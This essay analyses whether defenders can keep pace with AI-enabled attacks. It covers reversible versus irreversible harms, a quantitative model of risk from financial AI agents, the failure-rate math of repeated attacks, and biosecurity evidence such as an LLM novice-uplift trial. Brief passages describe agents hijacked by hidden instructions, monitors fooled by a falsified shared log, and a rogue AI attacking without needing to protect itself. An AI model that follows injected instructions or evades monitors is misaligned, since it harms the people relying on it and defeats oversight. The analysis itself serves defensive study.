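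In software, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks without anyone listing them. Drexler cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with proven security guarantees. Lohn thinks that extending provable security significantly might take superhuman AI, or many AI systems at the level of human experts. Biology has nothing comparable, since nobody can rewrite the human body to a specification and prove that no virus will infect it.

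### Does the balance ever shift?

Some optimists argue that new technology has rarely moved the offense-defense balance very far, so the claim that AI will do so needs strong evidence. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million since the 1970s, giving criminals far more computing power, yet hackers haven't overwhelmed defenders. The rate of death in war varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, despite the arrival of tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Sequencing a human genome became a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. One explanation is that attackers must also defend. Conquerors have to hold the territory they take, and hackers have secrets of their own to protect, so a technology that favors attack or defense doesn't clearly favor one side.

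The best reply is that people build only what they can defend. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to read each other's coded messages, and sometimes succeeded. Today anyone can download encryption that even a major government probably can't break directly, although it might still steal the password. Online banking and shopping depend on this large shift toward defense. Without it, the internet would be smaller and hold less of value, and someone looking at that smaller internet would also conclude that hackers had never endangered much of it. Low losses are therefore weak evidence of a stable balance between offense and defense.

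The reply is more troubling outside computing. Many losses have stayed small because people limited their exposure, for instance by keeping their savings off insecure networks. They can't do the same with an airborne virus, because they have to keep breathing while a vaccine is developed.

The figures on war have similar problems. Deaths in war probably depend more on how much a nation will endure before it surrenders than on how easy it is to attack. The First World War, famous for its strong defenses, had one of the highest death rates on record. A pathogen, unlike an army, would keep spreading after a government surrendered. The long-run average also hides swings between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and a later return to normal doesn't undo the deaths from a large swing. The records also have a survivorship bias, because a civilization that had been wiped out could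 not have compiled them.

Rogue agents are another exception to the idea that attackers must also defend themselves. Two human armies with the same gas would both need masks, but an AI that no longer needed human workers could poison the atmosphere without having to protect itself.

The history gives some reason to expect defenders to keep up in recoverable domains, where they have had many rounds to adapt. The genome example is much weaker evidence because sequencing has been cheap for only a short time, and it reads DNA, whereas an attacker has to make a working pathogen and release it.

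### Where the examples come from

Most examples used to argue that defenders can tolerate failures come from fields where victims can usually recover. Victims can clearly recover from phishing and ransomware, and a country can recover from a manipulated election if another fair election follows. Whether infrastructure can recover from an attack depends on how much fails at once. Lohn discusses only computer conflict, but he warns that cyberattacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain.

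These writers mostly stop arguing for tolerating failures when the damage would be irreversible. In Lohn's account, defenders keep the most dangerous systems off the network. Bernardi and colleagues can turn to avoidance and defense, and Drexler wants to prevent attacks altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on doubting the danger, since they regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as the most speculative of the major risks. That is a forecast, and if it is wrong and the catastrophe can't be reversed, resilience doesn't help much.

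Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a society should accept an occasional attack that could end it. Participants disagree about whether such attacks are realistic, and about whether defenders can prevent nearly all of those that are.

### Evidence that would count

Researchers could test Drexler's bet in software now. A strong AI model would review a large program, the developers would fix everything it reported, and weaker models would then attack the same program. If the weaker models almost never found new holes, a better-resourced defender could expect to stay ahead. If they kept finding holes, extra resources would reduce successful attacks but not to near zero, and relying on the same approach in a domain where attacks are irreversible would be reckless.

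Observers can also partly measure the length of the quiet interval, the months between the leading developers gaining a capability and everyone else gaining it. Both its length and whether defenders use it matter. McCluskey suggested that if developers have to switch to AI with broad, open-ended goals in order to compete, that is a warning sign that something has gone wrong with the services approach.

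A long period without catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of fifty years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 95%, so fifty safe years are the most likely outcome even when the risk is ten times higher. Near misses would be more informative, because investigators could see which safeguards failed and whether several failed for the same reason.

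Extending this tolerance of failures to biology would require a different kind of evidence, showing that a society could rebuild even after one successful attack released a very bad pathogen in several cities at once. Defensive acceleration (d/acc), the program of speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, is partly an attempt to make such a recovery possible. Drexler's red teams could study the question in simulation, but they would need designs for the worst pathogens they could think of, and the AI systems that produced those designs would become targets. Lohn observes that copying a model trained on a large body of secrets would be much like stealing all of them.

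## The case for treating domains differently

A third position is that defenders should rely mainly on response where victims can repair their losses, and on prevention where nobody can. A shipping company, for example, would spend its money on backups and quick repairs and accept that ransomware will sometimes get in. A supplier of genetic material would build an ordering system that can't ship a dangerous sequence. Service-based defense could then have many gaps, as long as it had almost none where a successful attack would do permanent harm.

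Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that attackers have the easier task in biology, because a pathogen spreads quickly by itself while defenders have to detect it, vaccinate people and treat the sick. This is a reason to focus on prevention there. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this argument against the hope that powerful AI will also stop the attacks it makes easier. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But in a passage in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he adds up the chances across millions of people and a few years and sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

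His essay groups biological and cyber weapons together as weapons that AI could put in the hands of small groups. But the argument about unequal tasks concerns biology, and only part of it applies to computers. Like a pathogen, a worm can spread faster than defenders can respond for a while, but a software company can later send one patch to every machine and administrators can restore the files, while the deaths a pathogen causes are permanent.

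Amodei doesn't give a way to calculate how much prevention a given danger requires. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work this out mathematically for organizations, mainly financial ones, that let AI agents move money, edit records or run code. Attackers can hijack such an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a message it reads. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and label the work preliminary. Their model doesn't include pathogens, so it applies to biology only by analogy. Nagaraj and Lee chose its numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

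### Probability, severity and reach

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the money the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to AI agents:

expected harm ≈ P × S × B

P is the probability that the agent does something harmful during a session, S is the severity of the harm, and B is its reach, the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, and the agent takes T steps before a person checks its work, then P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. S is the size of the damage times (1 − r), where r is the chance that defenders notice in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair the damage.

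In the example, an agent takes 12 steps. Normally h is 0.4%, so P is about 5%, and r is 85%. During an attack, h rises to 18%, which raises P to about 91%, while r drops to 25% and reach grows by a factor of 2.5. Together, these changes multiply expected harm by about 240. Multiplying the factors' separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775 because an attack worsens all the factors at the same time.

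Better detection and faster repair raise r, and when r is close to 1, even frequent attacks do little harm. If nobody can undo an action, r is zero and backups don't help, so defenders have to make the action less likely or limit its reach.

### When response is fast enough

Containing a recoverable problem depends on responding in time. Nagaraj and Lee describe a trading agent whose borrowing is rising toward a limit that it would reach in 20 seconds. A monitor needs about 35 checks, on average, to detect the problem reliably. If it checks ten times a second, it raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to restrain the agent. If it checks every 30 seconds, the alarm comes after more than 17 minutes.

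Adding monitors helps less than one might expect, because they can share blind spots. If c is the correlation between their errors, then the error variance of N monitors together, as a fraction of the variance of one monitor, is

c + (1 − c) ÷ N

If c is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, five monitors cut the variance to 44% and a hundred cut it to just under 31%, but adding more never brings it below 30%. Nagaraj and Lee describe five monitors that all read the same activity log, so an attacker who falsifies the log fools all five. They apply the same point to AI monitors that run on the same underlying model. A defense made of many AI services also has this weakness if they all run on one company's model.

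### The core that monitoring doesn't reduce

Nagaraj and Lee then consider an agent that can make irreversible transfers. Their bank accepts an average loss of up to $2,500 over the worst 1% of sessions. Under the worst attack it plans for, about 0.59% of all sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. About 59% of the worst 1% of sessions therefore include one, so the average loss over that 1% must be at least $50,000 × 0.59, or nearly $30,000. In simulation it was about $148,000, because most of the transfers were larger than $50,000.

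Even if review and repair eliminated every other loss, the bank would still exceed its limit by a factor of almost 60. The cheapest design that met the limit made about 99% of irreversible transfers impossible, even though Nagaraj and Lee set the unit cost of prevention at four times that of review.

A version of the model that includes time leads to the same conclusion. If Λ is the hazard rate of an irreversible act, the probability of at least one such act in T years is

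1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. If the bank buys ten times as many monitors, the chance is still 18%. If it removes enough of the agent's dangerous abilities to halve the hazard rate, the chance falls to about 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee use the term "irreversible core" for the part of the risk that monitoring can't lower.

These conclusions follow from the premises, but they depend mostly on the assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible transfer. In the version with time, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the act is instantaneous and that its hazard rate depends only on what the agent is able to do. These assumptions almost immediately imply that monitoring can't help. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption about review by pointing out that a monitor learns of an instantaneous act only when it happens. They also concede that whether review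 can intercept a transfer depends on how a particular system is built, so the assumption needs a separate defense for each system.

"Irreversible" also means something milder here than it does in the single domain theorem. The bank can't recover the transfer, but it can survive losing $80,000. It can't stay within its own limit of $2,500, though a bank with a limit of $150,000 could meet that limit without any prevention. The argument is stronger when the loss is so great that no limit above zero makes sense. The model doesn't address whether a pandemic attack could cause such a loss.

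### Catching an action before it finishes

Suppose that review can stop a fraction q of the irreversible transfers. Nagaraj and Lee note that their minimum loss then falls to (1 − q) times its original value, so review can replace some of the prevention. If the simulated $148,000 loss falls in proportion, stopping 90% of these transfers reduces it to about $14,800, still six times the limit. Reviewers would have to stop about 98% to meet the limit.

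The number of sessions also matters. In a separate simulation, review could block irreversible transfers, but even the best review let one through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 irreversible transfers.

Many irreversible actions also take time to complete. A bank can hold a payment for an hour before it becomes final, or ask for a second confirmation. The longer the delay relative to the time monitors need, the more the payment behaves like a recoverable loss in the model. A monitor that needs 17 minutes on average would probably catch a payment held for an hour and miss one held for five minutes.

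Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the system beforehand, which lets them keep the conclusion that only prevention lowers the risk. But a delay accomplishes nothing unless someone is watching during it, and once it exists, better monitoring makes the bank safer. The claim that monitoring can't substitute for prevention therefore depends partly on how they define prevention.

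Attackers may also reveal themselves before they do anything irreversible, as the fictional LogiCore-7 did. The impossibility result excludes this case by assuming that monitoring can't stop an agent's misbehavior before the irreversible act.

Several of the preparations for a biological attack look like ordinary laboratory work. If police can sometimes tell the difference, watching for these preparations lowers the hazard rate. If they almost never can, Nagaraj and Lee's assumption is roughly right for biology, and defenders have to keep the dangerous materials out of attackers' reach.

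### Attackers choose their targets

Many firms may rely on one AI model. An attacker can break into a single firm, or can attack the shared model and hit all K firms at once. The shared model is better guarded, and attacking it is more likely to bring in the police. Nagaraj and Lee show that the attack on the shared model pays better when K is greater than

K* = (H + A − E + λv) ÷ (λM)

H is the cost of attacking the shared model, A is the expected penalty for doing so, and E is the cost of attacking one firm. An attack on one firm alone does damage v, and an attack through the shared model does damage M to each firm. λ is how much the attacker values damage.

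In an invented example, suppose H is $1 million, A is $500,000, E is $10,000, v is $50,000, M is $10,000 and λ is 1. The attacker then prefers the shared model once more than 154 firms use it. Doubling the cost of attacking the shared model raises the threshold to 254 firms, but for an attacker who values damage ten times as highly, the original threshold falls to about 20. Dividing protection among many services therefore still leaves an attractive target if they all run on the same model.

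Most attackers want money and pick easy victims, so the record of past incidents mostly reflects their behavior. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a few attackers want destruction, and the damage they do exceeds anything the others would cause, then the average loss across a small enough fraction of the worst cases depends only on those few attackers. Many years of repairable attacks are therefore weak evidence about how bad a rare destructive attack would be.

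Better detection of recoverable attacks might push attackers toward irreversible damage. Suppose a hostile group can spend a month either stealing money that the bank might recover or destroying records that nobody could restore. If the bank gets better at catching theft, the group has more reason to choose destruction. One of Nagaraj and Lee's theorems covers this effect, which they call deflection.

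Their result assumes that the attacker spends a fixed amount of effort. A real group could give up or move on to another victim, which would reduce both kinds of harm to the bank. The attacker also has to want the irreversible outcome. Ransomware gangs earn money by offering to restore files, so they have little reason to destroy them for good, and better antivirus software is unlikely to make them turn to pathogens. Deflection is more plausible for a state or a terrorist group that wants to do damage and has several ways of doing it.

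Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that AI systems that monitor activity, sort alerts and respond to intrusions can reduce recoverable losses, but lower the risk of irreversible ones only when defenders use them for prevention. For example, closer AI monitoring of payments leaves irreversible payments possible, but engineers can make some of them impossible by using AI to find permissions an agent doesn't need and then removing them.

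Prevention also keeps its value better as attackers improve. If an agent has no way to send irreversible payments, a more skillful attacker who hijacks it still can't send any, whereas a detector has to keep improving. But more capable attackers may find other routes to the same damage. Nagaraj and Lee add that prevention deters attacks, and that connected firms tend to buy too little of it because part of the benefit goes to the firms they are connected to.

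For a defender with a limited budget, they find that above a certain level of attacker ability, the amount of detection spending that is best for the system as a whole is zero. Before using this result to divide defensive spending, a defender should check whether the irreversible actions really leave no time to intervene. If they do leave time, cutting detection to zero would remove a defense that works.

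### Do whole domains sort?

Most domains contain both recoverable and irreversible losses. Nagaraj and Lee sort harms rather than domains, and say that every domain has both reversible and irreversible harms. A coding agent can make bad edits to a separate copy of a program, which its owner can discard, or it can delete the live database. Computer intrusions range from nuisances to permanent losses. Biology is mixed too, since society recovers from an outbreak that doctors contain in one town.

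Labeling a whole domain recoverable or irreversible can be misleading. A government that regards computer networks as recoverable might neglect the few systems whose loss would be permanent, and if it regards biology as irreversible, it might neglect the hospitals and vaccines that keep most outbreaks small. Sorting individual attacks would be more accurate, but defenders often can't tell at the start how an attack will end.

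In the model, whoever deploys an agent decides which harms to track, and the division into reversible and irreversible harms is an input to the theorems. A hospital and its insurer could classify the same theft of patient records differently and both apply the theorems correctly, so the mathematics can't settle disputed cases.

Measurement could settle more of them. For each serious type of attack, investigators would need to know how much time passes between the first sign a defender could notice and the point of no return, and how long defenders take to notice and act. Exercises in which testers play the attackers would provide an estimate of q by showing how often defenders act in time. A domain would be easy to classify if nearly all or almost none of its serious attacks left defenders enough time. Nagaraj and Lee leave several related unknowns for later work, including how quickly real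 agents go out of bounds, how many of the monitors in use read the same log, and how much a particular control lowers the hazard rate.

Researchers could also test for deflection by comparing attacks on an industry before and after it improved its detection. They would have to count the irreversible attacks and not just calculate their share of the total, because that share would rise even if better detection had only reduced the recoverable attacks.

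Biology would be the hardest domain to classify this way. Testers can place suspicious DNA orders to see whether suppliers refuse them, but nobody can ethically release a dangerous pathogen to find out whether society recovers.

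## How low the failure rate must be when attacks repeat

Test orders can show how often a DNA supplier's screening fails per attempt, but attackers may try many times. Even a tiny failure rate per attempt can make it nearly certain that an attacker will succeed at least once over a long series.

Let p be the per-attempt failure rate. The defense stops one attempt with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, the defense stops all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

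1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defense that stops 99% of attacks has a failure rate p of 1%. The chance that it fails at least once is close to 10% over 10 attempts and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100.

A government can also start from the total risk R that it is willing to accept and solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

Holding the total risk to 10% over 1,000 attempts requires a p of about 1 in 9,500. When R is small, the required p is close to R ÷ n, so ten times as many attempts require a failure rate ten times lower. To be 95% confident from testing alone that p was no higher than 1 in 9,500, testers would have to run more than 28,000 independent mock attacks without a failure.

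### What one success costs

In a recoverable domain, none of this is very alarming. If each successful attack costs L, the expected loss over n attempts is n × p × L. A company that faces 100 attempts at a p of 1%, and loses $1 million each time one succeeds, should expect to lose about $1 million. Halving p would halve the expected loss. The 63% chance of at least one success matters little to the company because it can survive each loss, and a second loss costs about as much as the first.

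An irreversible loss ends the series, so it also takes away everything that would have come later. Suppose the future is worth v a year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which people give less weight to benefits that are further off. With no danger of permanent loss, the whole future is worth v ÷ r. A hazard rate h shrinks the value of later years in the same way as discounting does, because the benefits of any year arrive only if no permanent loss has happened by then. The future is then worth

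v ÷ (r + h)

At a discount rate of 2%, a future without hazard is worth 50 times v. A hazard rate of 1% lowers that to about 33 times v, removing a third of the value. Recoverable attacks would have to destroy a third of each year's value forever to do as much damage. The fraction depends heavily on the discount rate, and at 5% the same hazard removes only a sixth.

In a recoverable domain, each percentage point cut from p reduces losses by the same amount. In an irreversible domain, cutting the hazard from 2% to 1% adds about 8 times v, while cutting it from 1% to zero adds nearly 17 times v. Defenders who have already made an irreversible attack rare therefore gain more from the next percentage point than from the previous one, although it may also be harder to achieve.

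The hazard rate is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by p. If p is 1%, one attempt a year gives a hazard rate of about 1% per year.

### When failures come together

Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, and dropping it can help or hurt the defender. If an attack must get past three layers that each miss one attack in ten, and the layers fail independently, the chance p that it gets past all three is 1 in 1,000. But if all three layers run on the same AI model, and 1% of attacks defeat that model, p is at least 1%, ten or more times as high, even though each layer still misses only one attack in ten.

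For a given average success rate, correlation between attempts lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose a defense has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, and if it doesn't, none do. The average attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 10%, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, however, the defender should expect about ten losses. Correlation therefore helps a defender who can't survive even one loss, but hurts one who could survive one loss but not ten.

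### Attackers and defenders who learn

The basic formula also assumes p is constant, though attackers may improve with practice. If p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 27%. If p stayed at 0.1%, it would be about 5%.

Defenders learn too, and over long periods this affects the total risk more than almost anything else. A constant hazard of 2% a year gives about a 64% chance of at least one failure over 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If defenders halve the hazard every year, it runs 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, and the total risk never exceeds about 4%, half of it in the first year.

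If the hazard halves every ten years instead, the total risk over 50 years is about 25%. If it falls more and more slowly, to 1% in the second year, 0.67% in the third and 0.5% in the fourth, the total is only about 9% over 50 years, but it keeps rising toward certainty. A falling hazard therefore gives lasting safety only if it falls fast enough for the sum of the yearly hazards to level off.

When a loss would be permanent, defenders have to learn from failed attacks or smaller successful ones, and they might miss the lesson. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons, sprayed material from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that neighbors complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

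### Fewer attempts

Deterrence lowers n, the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), cutting attempts from 100 to 50 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 39%, almost the same effect as halving p. But the attackers who give up first are probably those with the most to lose, and Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of people who would attack despite deterrence.

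In 1990, police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its biological and chemical weapons facilities. It didn't revive the biological program until 1992, so arrests for an unrelated offense delayed that program by about two years. But Bleek also found that repeated failure didn't discourage the cult, and that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened it.

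Deterrence by punishment requires identifying the attacker. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in an item in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, judges that investigators have become better at tracing biological attacks since 2001 but still aren't fully ready for the next one. Attackers who give up on one weapon may also turn to another, the deflection that Nagaraj and Lee describe. Aum eventually switched from biological to chemical weapons, which did terrible harm to people on the subway but moved the cult away from weapons that might spread by themselves.

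### Counting biological attacks

Applying the formula to mass-casualty biology requires a value for n, and published counts differ widely:

- *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Other estimates that it reviews range from 0.35 to 3.5 events a year.
- *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by violent groups and individuals counts 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020.
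- *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019.

Most of these events have little to do with mass casualties. Many of the incidents behind the first count were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. In that case, anthrax letters mailed to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* describes another well-known case, in which the Rajneeshee cult contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella in 1984. Salmonella makes people ill but isn't the sort of germ that could start a deadly pandemic.

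If n counts only serious attempts at killing on a large scale, it is close to zero. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) counted one group, Aum, that had ever tried this with biological agents. Bleek counts Aum and the 2001 letters as the only two known non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. Neither used a disease that spreads easily between people, so the public record may contain no serious attempt at the kind of attack people worry about most.

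The head of Aum's biological program had done doctoral work in virology, and the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990 it sprayed what its members believed was a deadly toxin near an airport, the Japanese parliament and two American naval bases. It tried again with anthrax in 1993. Apparently nobody was hurt, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Much of this comes from interviews with former members in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study Bleek worked on at an early stage.

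Nobody has caused a biological catastrophe on purpose, but that record puts only a loose limit on p. If n independent attempts have all failed, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n when n is large. After 123 failures, p could still be as high as 2.4%, and after 33 it could be nearly 9%. If only two attempts count, it could be as high as 78%.

If attackers instead make one serious attempt a year, which is a generous reading of the record, p would have to be about 1 in 475 to hold the total risk to 10% over 50 years. To establish that from experience alone, defenders would have to see about 1,400 attempts fail, which would take about 1,400 years.

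### Obstacles in a row

Studying why attempts fail is more promising than counting attempts. Bleek thinks Aum's biological program probably failed at the first major obstacle, obtaining a dangerous agent, and that several later obstacles would probably have stopped it anyway. When an attack must clear a series of obstacles, p is the product of the chances of clearing each one, given that the attacker has cleared those before it. With five obstacles and a 20% chance of clearing each, p is about 0.03%. If AI raised each chance to 40%, p would be 32 times as high, or about 1%. Modest help at every stage could therefore raise p more than a lot of help at one stage.

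The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and one randomly chosen group could also use the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

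The main test consisted of three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and the AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's.

That range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

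Other measures favored the AI group. It had more successes at four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main test. Across five independent tasks, a 1.4-fold advantage would multiply to more than fivefold. The model estimated only about a 1.3-fold advantage for completing the three core tasks together, perhaps because people who manage one task tend to manage the next.

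The results surprised people who had watched AI beat biologists in written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that measures AI abilities, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

None of this measures p directly. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, the tasks were separate, and nobody had to hide from the police or spread a disease. These conditions suggest that a real novice would do worse. But a real attacker could have more than eight weeks, some training, and a newer model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

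### Newer models

The age of the models may be the biggest problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. One task began with choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the main difficulty seemed to be the hands-on work.

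But many of the 56 asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of about 21%. It could also be lower, because the people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models often gave bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect.

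Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet. The gap between o3's test scores and the participants' results showed that better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. Still, the completed trial is only weak evidence that current models are safe in the hands of novices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help.

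### From a trial to a yearly risk

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to turn evidence of this kind into a yearly probability, the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They answered before they knew the trial's results, and most answered again afterward. They also considered what they would believe if a repeat of the trial in 2026 had a different result.

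The last column below extends each median forecast over 50 years on the unrealistic assumption that the yearly chance never changes.

| What the forecasters knew or assumed | Median chance in 2028 | Chance over 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial's results | 0.3% | 14% |
| After the results | 0.2% | 10% |
| A repeat finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | 30% |
| A repeat finds that half of the participants succeed | 1.3% | 48% |

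These figures shouldn't go directly into the formula for irreversible loss, because they include laboratory accidents and because society could recover from an outbreak that killed 100,000 people. If one such outbreak in a hundred led to a permanent loss, a 0.3% yearly chance of an outbreak would become a yearly hazard rate of 0.003%, or about a 0.15% chance of permanent loss over 50 years. No data support the figure of one in a hundred, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

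The forecasters also disagreed widely before they saw the results. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The estimates converged considerably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, but this agreement is reassuring only if the evidence they shared was good. Most of them had overestimated how well the novices would do. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% success in the AI group.

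### Data that would narrow the estimate

Repeating the trial with current models would help most, but the new trial would have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate would require just over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Recording how far each person got, as Hong and colleagues did, would make a smaller trial more informative. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, so a result near 25% would be a clear warning.

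Researchers should also test people with some laboratory training. These people start closer to success, and Aum's program suggests that groups with serious intentions will recruit them. A small improvement for them could matter more than a large one for novices.

The most useful evidence for estimating n would be a shared register of attempts, including those police stopped early. It would separate hoaxes and poisonings from attempts at mass killing, and record how far each attacker got and what stopped them. Intelligence agencies probably hold some of this information and have good reasons not to publish the technical parts, but they could release the counts. If most attempts failed at the same obstacle, defenders would know where AI help would raise p the most.

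## Whether detection can outrun an attack that spreads by itself

The calculations for repeated attacks gave each success a fixed cost, L. When an attack spreads by itself, the cost depends on how quickly defenders respond. If the number of cases doubles every T days and the response takes D days, cases multiply by

2^(D/T)

Suppose 100 people have caught a virus whose cases double every three days, and nothing slows it for 30 days. The number of cases doubles ten times, multiplying by 1,024 to reach about 100,000. Halving the delay to 15 days would result in about 3,200 cases, about 97% fewer.

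Shortening the delay by one doubling time halves the expected number of cases, as does halving the per-attempt failure rate. Cases of this virus double every three days, so a health department that acts three days sooner reduces expected cases as much as a DNA supplier that misses half as many dangerous orders.

The formula eventually overstates growth, because an outbreak slows as fewer people remain to infect and as frightened people stay at home. It also assumes that the response works, meaning that it pushes the reproduction number, R, below 1 so that the outbreak shrinks. If each infected person infects three others, that requires preventing more than two-thirds of infections. Weaker measures only lengthen the doubling time.

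### Where the days go

After the first infection, someone has to take a sample, a laboratory has to test it, an analyst has to recognize what the result means, officials have to choose a response, and the public has to carry it out. The delays add up, and the infection grows by some factor during each one, so its total growth is the product of those factors.

The early steps of detection are the best measured. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal program that tests sewage from areas with about 45% of the US population. The median time from taking a sample to entering the result in the federal database fell from 14 days in 2022 to 7 days in 2023 and 2024. If cases double every three days, they grow 25-fold in 14 days and fivefold in 7. Of the 7 days, the laboratory needed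 only two or three, and uploading the result took about four. Most health departments still uploaded results by hand.

These tests mostly use PCR, which looks for particular genetic sequences, so they find only the germs on a list, which had 31 entries by the end of 2024. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a virus nobody has seen before. The Center for Health Security (2026) notes that it has been slower and more expensive than PCR, though costs have fallen.

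The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio Detection, runs this kind of surveillance with partners in a network called CASPER. Its fastest result so far took seven days, according to SecureBio (2026). The partners collected a sample on March 9, 2026, found measles in it and told the local health authorities on March 16. SecureBio sees a way to cut this to five days and, with heavy investment, to three. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes weekly sampling, which adds an average wait of three and a half days before a virus in the sewer gets into a sample.

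It can take far longer to recognize a new germ. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* gives the example of mpox clade Ib, a new strain whose outbreak began in September 2023. Scientists identified the strain in January 2024, and the first validated PCR test for it came in August 2024.

COVID-19 shows how long the later steps can take even when people know something is wrong. Wuhan's authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, although Chinese laboratories had worked it out days earlier. The government locked down Wuhan on January 23. The table combines those intervals with the sewage figures, assuming a three-day doubling time throughout.

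| Step | Days | Growth in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next weekly sewage sample | 3.5 | 2.2-fold |
| Sample to health department, at SecureBio's best speed | 7 | 5-fold |
| Announcement of the Wuhan cluster to published genome | 11 | 13-fold |
| Published genome to Wuhan lockdown | 12 | 16-fold |
| Total | 33.5 | about 2,300-fold |

The steps come from different systems and countries, so the total is only an illustration, but it suggests that a 30-day delay isn't pessimistic. Even if sampling and testing were instantaneous, cases could still grow about 200-fold in the other 23 days.

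### How many people must be infected first

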